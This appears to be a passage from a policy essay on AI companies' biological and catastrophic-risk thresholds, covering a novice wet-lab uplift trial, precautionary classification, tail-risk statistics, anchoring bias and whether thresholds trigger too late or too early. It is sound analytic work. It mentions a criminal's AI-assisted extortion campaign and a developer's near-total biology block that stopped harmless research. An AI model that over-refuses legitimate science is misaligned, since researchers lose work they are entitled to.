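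Outsiders may also find OpenAI's decisions harder to check. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card for that earlier model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. Companies that disclose more are easier to criticize, as MCNAIR's review shows, and this may discourage others from publishing as much.

### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked whether AI companies' biological tests measured the risk that someone would develop a weapon. At the time, most public studies with people had tested written plans, and the few done in laboratories were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial.

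The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and they were blocked from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. This comparison is close to the one in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds.

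The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and only nine did.

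| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Central tasks, later statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
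| A typical task of this kind, later statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio above 1 favors AI. The P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, and researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. By that standard, AI did not significantly improve the main result or, among all participants, performance on any single task. The result for regular attenders is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

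Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. For each of those four tasks, the researchers estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. They did much of this analysis after the fact, to make up for the small number of people who finished.

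#### A result too uncertain to settle much

The interval for the main result runs from a quarter of the control group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The result is therefore compatible with AI hindering people and with AI doubling the number who succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

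The later estimate for a typical task probably rules out a benefit of more than 2.6 times. Whether that is reassuring depends on what OpenAI means by "meaningful" help. If a 40% increase counts, the best estimate meets the threshold, but if a tripling is required, even the upper limit falls short. OpenAI doesn't specify either, so a better trial alone wouldn't show whether the threshold had been met.

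The trial also gives mixed evidence on the dispute over tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that seeing someone do the work matters. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But more than half of the people without AI also grew cells, a task experts had expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences or suggested the wrong materials. More accurate written answers could fix that, and newer models may already provide them.

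The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them, which made the work easier than a real project. But the participants had only four hours of training with AI models, and a determined attacker would probably practice more. Two in five of those in the AI group also never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

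The results came out in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began, and by then the companies had released better models. A company that waited for a trial like this before each release would always have to judge its new model using evidence from an older one.

### Acting because a threshold can't be ruled out

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. Anthropic therefore released the model in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of protections in its policy at the time. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because nobody can show that it hasn't. OpenAI soon did the same with its ChatGPT agent.

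Opus 4 was also one of the models the novices used that summer. The trial couldn't rule out a large benefit, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious.

The argument for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. A company should add protections when

P(dangerous) × cost of missing a dangerous model > P(harmless) × cost of restricting a harmless one

If missing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as needlessly restricting a harmless one, the company should act as soon as the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Even if the company judges a model "unlikely" to have crossed a threshold, the chance that it has might still be 10% or 20%, well above 2%.

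Anthropic applies this reasoning openly to CB-1 but only partly to CB-2. Its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that the model had not met CB-2, but describes this judgment as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic left the classification unchanged but added broader restrictions on biology, which it kept for Fable 5.1 and extended to Opus 5.5. Users get much of the protection this way, but the formal threshold becomes a poor guide to what the company does, so outsiders can't predict when it will add or remove restrictions.

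Fable 5's near-total block on biology questions has hindered researchers because it also stopped harmless questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons. Biomedical organizations can also apply for access to Mythos to get around the blocks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting eases the restrictions for established laboratories, but probably helps less for students or small companies that can't easily prove their intentions.

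Precaution can also give developers less reason to keep testing. Anthropic says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections that threshold requires are already in place. That saves effort, but a model could keep a precautionary label indefinitely without anyone finding out whether the label is right. The automated tests can't show that a model is below the threshold if it already passes most of them. A laboratory trial might, but it would have to be large. If about 7% of novices succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, a trial would need roughly 600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out that the model doubles the success rate. That is about eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

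## What can past disasters tell us about a worse one?

The history of terrorism and epidemics gives good reason to expect disasters worse than any so far, but it doesn't give a reliable probability for an attack that uses a new technology. The standard methods of estimating that probability all assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect, but they differ in which part of the past they use. People who estimate such probabilities by judgment tend to rely too much on whatever number or disaster they already have in mind.

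### Which past cases count?

A biological attack that killed thousands would count as bioterrorism, as terrorism and as a disease outbreak. Each category has its own historical rate, so the probability depends on which category the estimator chooses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually raise it against the view that a probability is a frequency, but in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that rival views have versions of it as well, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. An expert who relies on judgment instead of counting therefore still faces the problem.

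The first two rows of the table come from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013). Clauset and Woodard used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely it was that at least one would kill as many people as the September 11 attack on New York. The last row follows from an estimate in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 now occurs every 59 years on average.

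| Past cases | Event | Chance in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological attacks | At least 2,749 deaths | 2%, with a 90% interval of 0 to 9% |
| All deadly terrorist attacks | At least 2,749 deaths | 35%, with a 90% interval of 18 to 67% |
| Epidemics | People die at least as fast as in COVID-19 | About 50% |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, even though it is for a far larger event. Chemical and biological attacks are the closest match in weapon and motive, but there have been so few that the estimate based on them is very uncertain. Terrorism as a whole provides thousands of cases, but most involve guns or bombs. Epidemics spread as a contagious weapon would, but nobody intended them.

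Estimates from the same data can differ depending on how the attacks are sorted. Clauset and Woodard got 48% when they used only international attacks, where the attacker and target came from different countries. That figure and the 35% for all attacks can't both be right, because all attacks include the international ones. When they sorted all the attacks by weapon, estimated each group separately and combined the results, the overall chance rose to 56%. The intervals around these figures overlap, so the data don't show which estimate is best.

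The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently, though they can't solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million policies, but they can't solve the problem for a company that wants the probability of one unprecedented attack.

### Will the next one break the record?

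Suppose that someone has settled on a set of n past disasters, and that their sizes and the size of the next one all come from the same unchanging distribution. Any of the n + 1 disasters is then equally likely to be the largest, so

P(the next disaster is the worst so far) = 1/(n + 1)

The rule holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as it is continuous, so that no two disasters tie. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC onwards. By this rule, the next epidemic of that kind has a 1 in 73 chance (1.4%) of being deadlier than all of them, including the Black Death.

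A small chance per event can become a large one over many events. After n disasters, the chance that at least one of the next m sets a new record is m/(n + m). At the rate of 2007, terrorists would carry out about 20,000 deadly attacks in a decade. Given 13,274 past attacks, the chance of a new record in that decade would be 60%. Clauset and Woodard forecast only a 19 to 46% chance of an attack as large as September 11 in such a decade. They took into account that September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in their data. The simple formula doesn't account for that gap or estimate how much worse the next record would be.

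### What a clean record can rule out

Some disasters have never happened at all. If the yearly chance of one is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this limit a 95% upper confidence bound.

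| Years without the disaster | 3/n | Exact yearly limit | Chance in the next ten years at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150%, which is impossible | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 25 | 12% | 11% | 70% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 10% |

After Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, about 25 years passed without the mass-casualty attack that several officials had predicted. On its own, that record doesn't rule out a 70% chance of such an attack in the following decade, but it isn't evidence that the chance is that high, because a yearly chance of zero would fit the record even better.

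If AI has changed the danger, the first row is the relevant one. In May 2025, less than two years ago, Anthropic first released a model that it thought might give dangerous help with weapons. The lack of an attack since then is almost no evidence for someone who believes such models make a large difference, though anyone who believes they make little difference can count the earlier decades too. The formula can't be used to work out how much difference the models make, and it also fails if attacks come in clusters or if some went unnoticed.

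### How much worse could it be?

The sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. Above some minimum size u, the share of events larger than x is (u/x)ᵃ. The number a is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the more common the giant events are. Adding up this share over all sizes above u gives u/(a − 1), the average amount by which events exceed u. If a is greater than 1, then

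average size of events above u = a/(a − 1) × u

Clauset and Woodard report an exponent of 2.4 for attacks that kill at least ten people. This is the density exponent, which describes how common attacks of a particular size are. The formula uses the tail exponent, which describes how common attacks of at least that size are and is lower by one. So a is 1.4, and the average is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5 times the minimum. Using 2.4 in the formula would incorrectly give 1.7.

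By this estimate, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people kill 3,500 on average. Half would kill fewer than about 1,640, but about one in 25 would kill more than 10,000. So if a threshold covers harm "comparable to or worse than" a past event, the average harm it covers can be well above the harm from that event.

The multiple depends heavily on the data.

| Data | Density exponent | Tail exponent | Average above u |
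|---|---|---|---|
| RAND-MIPT database, all attacks | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 times u |
| Global Terrorism Database | 2.91 | 1.91 | 2.1 times u |
| RAND-MIPT database, international attacks | 1.93 | 0.93 | No finite value |

The formula doesn't work in the last row because a is below 1. Giant events are then so common that the average of the data tends to keep growing as more events occur. The true average must still be finite, since no attack can kill more people than there are, but the formula can't give it.

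The power law itself may also be wrong. Clauset and Woodard tried two other curves and found that their data couldn't distinguish them from a power law. With the same minimum of ten deaths, the chance of a September 11-sized attack in the period was 30% under the power law, 19% under one alternative and 11% under the other. All three curves fit the attacks that happened, and they differ mostly in the chances they give for larger ones, for which there are hardly any data.

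### Pandemics have even heavier tails

Cirillo and Taleb estimate a tail exponent of about 0.62 for epidemic deaths, which would make the average death toll infinite if there were no limit on how many people could die. They therefore cap deaths at the world's population, 7.7 billion. With that cap, they estimate that epidemics killing more than 200,000 people kill 20.1 million on average. The past epidemics of that size in their list killed an average of 13.9 million, so simply averaging past death tolls would underestimate the danger.

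They checked their result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20% and leaving out up to seven epidemics, and the exponent stayed below 1 each time. But 20% is a small error for such old records. Their own sources put deaths from the plague of Justinian anywhere between 25 and 100 million. The list also includes COVID-19 with about 133,500 deaths, the toll in April 2020, which shows how misleading a count can be while a disaster is still going on.

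Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fit them just as well. Epidemics he simulated from that distribution looked like the historical ones. The power law fit only the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, and its exponent kept changing with the minimum size he chose.

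His objection weakens the claim that the average is infinite, but it is hardly reassuring. His fitted curve has an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average of the data. More than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are now alive. Both curves fit the past, but their averages depend on disasters that nobody has seen.

Marani and colleagues avoided the population limit by measuring intensity, deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They used 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended. The tail exponent was 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's.

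They also found that the number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so they let the frequency change over time while keeping the distribution of intensity fixed. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur every 91 years on average at the rate of epidemics when it struck, but every 400 years at the rate of the past two decades. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the 400-year average would fall to 127 years.

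The paper's best-known figure is a 38% chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, but that is for a pandemic eight times as intense as the recorded one, to allow for the deaths that restrictions prevented. The same method gives 82% for the recorded intensity. The recorded intensity counts only reported deaths, so the real intensity of COVID-19 was somewhere in between.

### When technology changes the process

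Each of these methods works only if the same process produces past and future disasters. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold in the long term, since technology, population and politics change. Their estimates also reflect what police and intelligence services were doing at the time. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed their paper questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one distribution.

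A new technology could change how often people attack. In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts, the frequency of attacks affected the risk of a very large one more than the choice of statistical curve did. They estimated a 4 to 12% chance of an attack as large as September 11 within a decade if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 64 to 94% chance if there were 10,000.

Technology could also make each attack larger. Suppose 100 attacks have occurred, their sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4, and a new tool triples the size of every later attack. The next attack would then have a 4.6% chance of breaking the record instead of 1%, because 3 to the power of 1.4 is about 4.7. If the tool also doubled the number of attacks, record-breaking attacks would at first be about nine times as frequent. If it lowered the tail exponent from 1.4 to 1.2, the average attack above any given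 size would rise from 3.5 to 6 times that size.

Historians can measure such changes afterwards, as Marani and colleagues did for the frequency of epidemics. But before the first attacks with a new tool, there are no data to measure. The historical estimate is then only a starting point, and someone has to judge from other evidence how much the tool has changed the frequency or size.

### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

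A disaster that killed everyone could never appear in a historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of such disasters. This distortion, called an observation selection effect, arises because only some histories leave anyone to study them.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already worked out the size of the effect in a simple model. The model has 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption and a 10% chance that its inhabitants survive one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and inhabitants survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, while the true chance of an eruption is 50%, about 5.5 times as high.

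Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it doesn't make past frequencies a biased guide, because survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose there are also 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 10%.

| Type of planet | Inhabited, no past eruption | Inhabited, one past eruption | No longer inhabited |
|---|---|---|---|
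| 1,000 with a 50% chance | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 1,000 with a 10% chance | 900 | 10 | 90 |

People find no past eruption on 1,400 of these planets, and 900 of those, or 64%, are the safer type. People on one of the 1,400 would also get 64% if they ignored their survival and simply compared a 90% chance of a clean record with a 50% chance, because the distortion in the record and the evidence from survival cancel exactly.

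This calculation treats us as equally likely to live on any planet that still has inhabitants. A defender of the effect could reply that we should take our existence for granted, since we could never have observed its absence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that describes itself as extremely uncertain, answers with a version of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and, if still alive, must play again with either gun. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun it was, the player would have no reason to keep it. But a player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time, while one who switches survives both about one time in 1,000.

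According to the post, the effect returns only if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in a planet's history. The post gives no good reason for choosing that comparison, which is another reference class problem. Thomas's case seems stronger. Either way, the dispute matters little for disasters on the scale of past pandemics. If the inhabitants had a 99% chance of surviving an eruption, the underestimate would be only 0.5% even under Ćirković's formula.

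### How people judge

Many estimates in this field rely on experts' judgment, which is prone to distortions such as the anchoring effect, in which even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates toward it. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

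The anchoring effect has held up well in later experiments. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a related task with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, using questions such as the height of Mount Everest, and found a strong effect. The numbers they showed people were plainly too high or too low, but not random, so people could have taken them as hints. There is much less evidence that people are influenced by a number they merely happen to see nearby.

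Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by an irrelevant number. In a 2006 study, Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 3 chose about five months on average, and those who rolled 9 chose about eight.

A past pandemic carries real information, unlike a number spun on a wheel, so an estimate of the next one should move somewhat towards it. The anchoring effect would be any movement beyond what that information justifies. It could lead an assessor who starts from COVID-19 to underestimate the harm from a much worse weapon or overestimate the harm from a minor one.

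Tversky and Kahneman also described availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. K is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but most people think the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found a similar pattern for causes of death in 1978. Disease killed about 15 times as many Americans as accidents, but people thought the two killed about the same number. Someone who lived through COVID-19 can easily imagine another pandemic, but nobody can remember a catastrophe caused by automated AI research.

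None of these experiments involved people who write or apply AI thresholds, so the results can't show how strongly either effect influences the decisions those people make. A company could test this by giving two groups of its assessors the same evidence about a model, mentioning COVID-19 to one group and a much smaller outbreak to the other, and comparing their estimates.

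## Do these comparisons make developers act too late or too early?

Nobody has shown that comparing AI with past disasters makes developers consistently act too late or too early. Large risks fall below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, yet the company blocked almost all biology questions on a model it judged to be below that threshold. Experts who forecast these risks have erred in both directions. AI matched top virologists on a difficult test years earlier than they expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than they expected.

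A threshold is late if serious risk arises below it, and early if it triggers burdensome safeguards when there is no such risk. The same threshold can be late for one kind of user and early for another. Suppose a company restricts a model because it does well on a test meant for novices. If novices can't do much with the model in a laboratory, but experts could already do great harm with the previous model, the restriction came too early for novices and too late for experts. Even when a threshold is late, a company can still act in time by adding protections before its policy requires them.

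### Could serious risk arise below the thresholds?

California's law and OpenAI's document for regulators count only harm from a single incident, so they can miss many smaller harms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in one month, demanding up to $500,000 from each. If every victim had paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million. Even if California's law counted such campaigns together, it would take about 118 of them to reach its $1 billion threshold.

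Developers can reply that these frameworks are meant for catastrophes and that other measures deal with ordinary crime. Anthropic's security researchers, for example, reported that extortion campaign even though the company had no formal threshold for hacking. This reply is convincing for fraud and extortion, but less so for a series of small chemical attacks. The frameworks leave out both kinds of harm because they count only single incidents above a minimum size, and neither text derives these conditions from a past disaster.

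Anchoring CB-2 to COVID-19, which led to about 15 million deaths, leaves a gap. A model that helped a team make a novel weapon that could kill at most 500,000 people would not meet CB-2, because the weapon isn't comparable to COVID-19. The model wouldn't meet CB-1 either, because CB-1 covers known weapons. If less destructive weapons are also easier to make, models will be able to help make them before meeting CB-2.

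Accepting this gap may be reasonable. The largest disasters probably account for much of the expected harm, so a company with limited staff may be right to start with them. None of Anthropic's public verdicts on CB-2 has depended on how many people a weapon would kill, so the gap hasn't visibly delayed a decision so far.

A high standard of severity can also keep a whole subject out of a policy. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report doesn't treat hacking as one of its main threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company has to deal with it in practice. Anthropic did so when it restricted Mythos Preview, so here too its written policy lagged behind its actions.

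#### "Not met" as the default

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that unclear evidence favors the conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold, and that this can happen even when a company acts in good faith. To conclude that a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, a company needs evidence about nearly all the work of making a weapon, which it can't ethically test from start to finish. It can conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold by pointing to just one part of that work where the model seems weak.

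The effect could be strong even if each test is fairly good. Suppose a weapon requires six abilities, a model has all six, and each ability has its own test that independently has a 90% chance of detecting it. The chance that all six tests detect their abilities is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A company that cleared the model after any one weak result would therefore clear a dangerous model 47% of the time.

A team needs every part of an attack to work, so a real weakness in one part may stop it, but only if nobody on the team can make up for the weakness. The burden of proof is a better basis for the default classification. Under precautionary classification, which Anthropic applies to CB-1, one weak result is not enough to clear a model. A company can adopt that rule without changing the past event in its threshold.

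Anthropic may be reluctant to declare a threshold met, though. Its old policy tied higher thresholds to very expensive protections or even a pause, and GovAI reports that the company itself cited the resulting incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy. Version 3.0 committed Anthropic only to keep at least its existing protections when a model reaches either weapons threshold. Declaring CB-2 therefore burdens the company less than it would have under the old approach, which makes an honest verdict more likely but also means the declaration does less to protect people.

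#### Definitions that change as models approach them

Anthropic dropped its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher two weeks after writing that this capability was becoming hard to rule out. It reworded CB-2 two days before it released Opus 4.8. In July 2026 it tightened its remaining research threshold, four months before disclosing that it had met that threshold. All three changes probably made the policy harder to trigger.

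Because of such changes, Mowshowitz takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change the line or find some other way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if the line had been crossed if a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they could never risk writing a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold, and he wants companies to accept some real sacrifices even when they have come to think a rule is silly.

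One argument for revising definitions is that people often can't see what is wrong with one until a model comes close to meeting it. According to GovAI, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind its competitors, or kept it and used an escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own added risk was small. GovAI prefers Anthropic's decision to drop the promise and explain why, though it worries that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken theirs.

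If companies were only correcting bad wording, some of the corrections would probably make thresholds easier to reach. One part of the CB-2 revision did this by lowering the required harm. Three changes in the same direction could also be a coincidence, since that happens one time in four if each direction is equally likely. Two decisions also count against the pattern. OpenAI declared Astra Critical under its old framework after promising a new one, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met even after making it harder to meet. The pattern is worth watching, but three changes are too few to establish a habit.

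#### Comparison with rival models

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) share the Frontier Model Forum's worry about "risk creep" when companies compare new models with existing ones. They find that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes modern AI systems. They recommend that companies state their baseline and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

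The exceptions developers make because of rivals have grown over time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, the company could consider loosening them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

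The argument for these exceptions is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Similar reasoning sometimes appears in biology. One more laboratory working with a virus that many laboratories already have adds less risk than the first laboratory to work with a new virus.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, although companies struggle to judge even their own models. Attackers would also have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Suppose ten people want to misuse a model and only four know that a rival's unprotected one would help them. If the company removes the protections from its own, better-known model, the number who can get help rises from four to ten.

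They also point out that no aviation regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They give no example of a company lowering its protections on these grounds, so the drift remains a possibility that the policies allow.

This problem arises when a company stops comparing AI with the past and compares it with the present instead. A fixed historical baseline prevents this, whatever its other faults.

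### What experts forecast and what happened

To judge whether a threshold is late or early, we need an estimate of the risk that doesn't depend on the threshold. The closest thing is a set of forecasts from 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it under thirteen different assumptions about what AI could do.

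| Assumption | Median expert's chance for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protections against misuse of models and legally required screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An epidemic in this survey kills at least 100,000 people, so the rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The last two rows suggest that the experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If they are right, introducing safeguards late would allow many deaths that earlier action could have prevented.

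Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. AI could probably also give good answers to long questions about biological risk by then, which was another ability on the list. A company that planned its safeguards around the experts' dates would have been at least five years late by the experts' own standard.

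This doesn't show that the real risk had risen to 1.5%. The institute later surveyed a different group about an almost identical event, an outbreak causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By then o3 had already matched the virologists, yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was still 0.3%. The two groups may have differed, or perhaps people find a test score more alarming when they imagine it than when a model has achieved it and no disaster has followed.

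The 77 participants in the second survey also predicted the results of the large laboratory trial with novices. They overestimated how much AI would help, and the people who knew most about the work made the least accurate predictions.

| Group | Forecast success without AI | Forecast success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 generalist forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole sample | 12% | 27% |
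| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated with new models in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

The researchers also asked about a more worrying result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median chance of an outbreak would then rise to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the novices' success rate would therefore only slightly more than double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many things that AI doesn't affect, such as whether anyone wants to cause one.

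The experts thus underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated the practical danger. A threshold based on scores could therefore make developers act too early, even if one based on forecasts of those scores made them act too late. The forecasts are too imprecise to support a more exact conclusion. In the first round of the second survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. An expert at the top of that range would consider some thresholds too late that an expert at the bottom would consider far too early.

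### Could the thresholds trigger safeguards too soon?

One reason to think thresholds are too early is the choice of anchor. COVID-19 was far worse than any known biological attack, so a company that plans for something like it may be guarding against a very unlikely event. Many things would also have to go right for the attacker. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report gives a range for each of the three steps to a catastrophe with a novel weapon.

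| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A given actor tries to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19 | 1 to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1 to 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade | 5 to 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 |

The last two rows are the products of the first three. Anthropic puts the overall chance between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches its figures if there are about ten such actors.

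Precautions against an unlikely disaster aren't excessive if the harm is large enough. Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. If that means 150 million deaths, the top of the probability range gives 3 million expected deaths per decade and the bottom gives 7,500. Three million would justify very expensive safeguards, while 7,500 might still justify some, but not necessarily a ban on most biology questions. Planning for the worst case is a mistake only if a company ignores how unlikely it is, and a capability threshold doesn't account for that likelihood.

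Mowshowitz doubts that the chance is so low. There are only three steps, and in his view the first is already happening, since Anthropic says that several states probably have weapons programs. Accidental releases have happened before. The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps, which is in dispute. But a state with a weapons program isn't necessarily trying to make something worse than COVID-19. Even so, if three of the ten actors were certain to try, the top of the range would rise from 2% to about 7%.

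The steps may also become easier, so a company can rely on their difficulty only as long as someone keeps checking it. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* looks at individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that currently make this very unlikely and proposes ways to tell whether AI is weakening them.

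#### Test scores and practical help

Models do much better on written tests than the people using them have done in laboratories, so a company that acts on scores will tend to act early. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that this problem is worse in biology than in hacking because a model can find a flaw in software and attack it directly, but a person who wants to cause harm with biology must still obtain materials and do physical work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, with no clear line. Its index, which combines several biological tests into one score, has risen across generations of models, but it can't measure how much more dangerous a novice has become.

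This argument applies better to CB-1 than to CB-2. Anthropic has treated CB-1 as met since 2025 without proof that novices can do much more with its models than without them, and the laboratory trial was too small to show whether that was too early. For CB-2, Anthropic already gives more weight to experts' opinions than to test scores.

### Two months without biology on Fable 5

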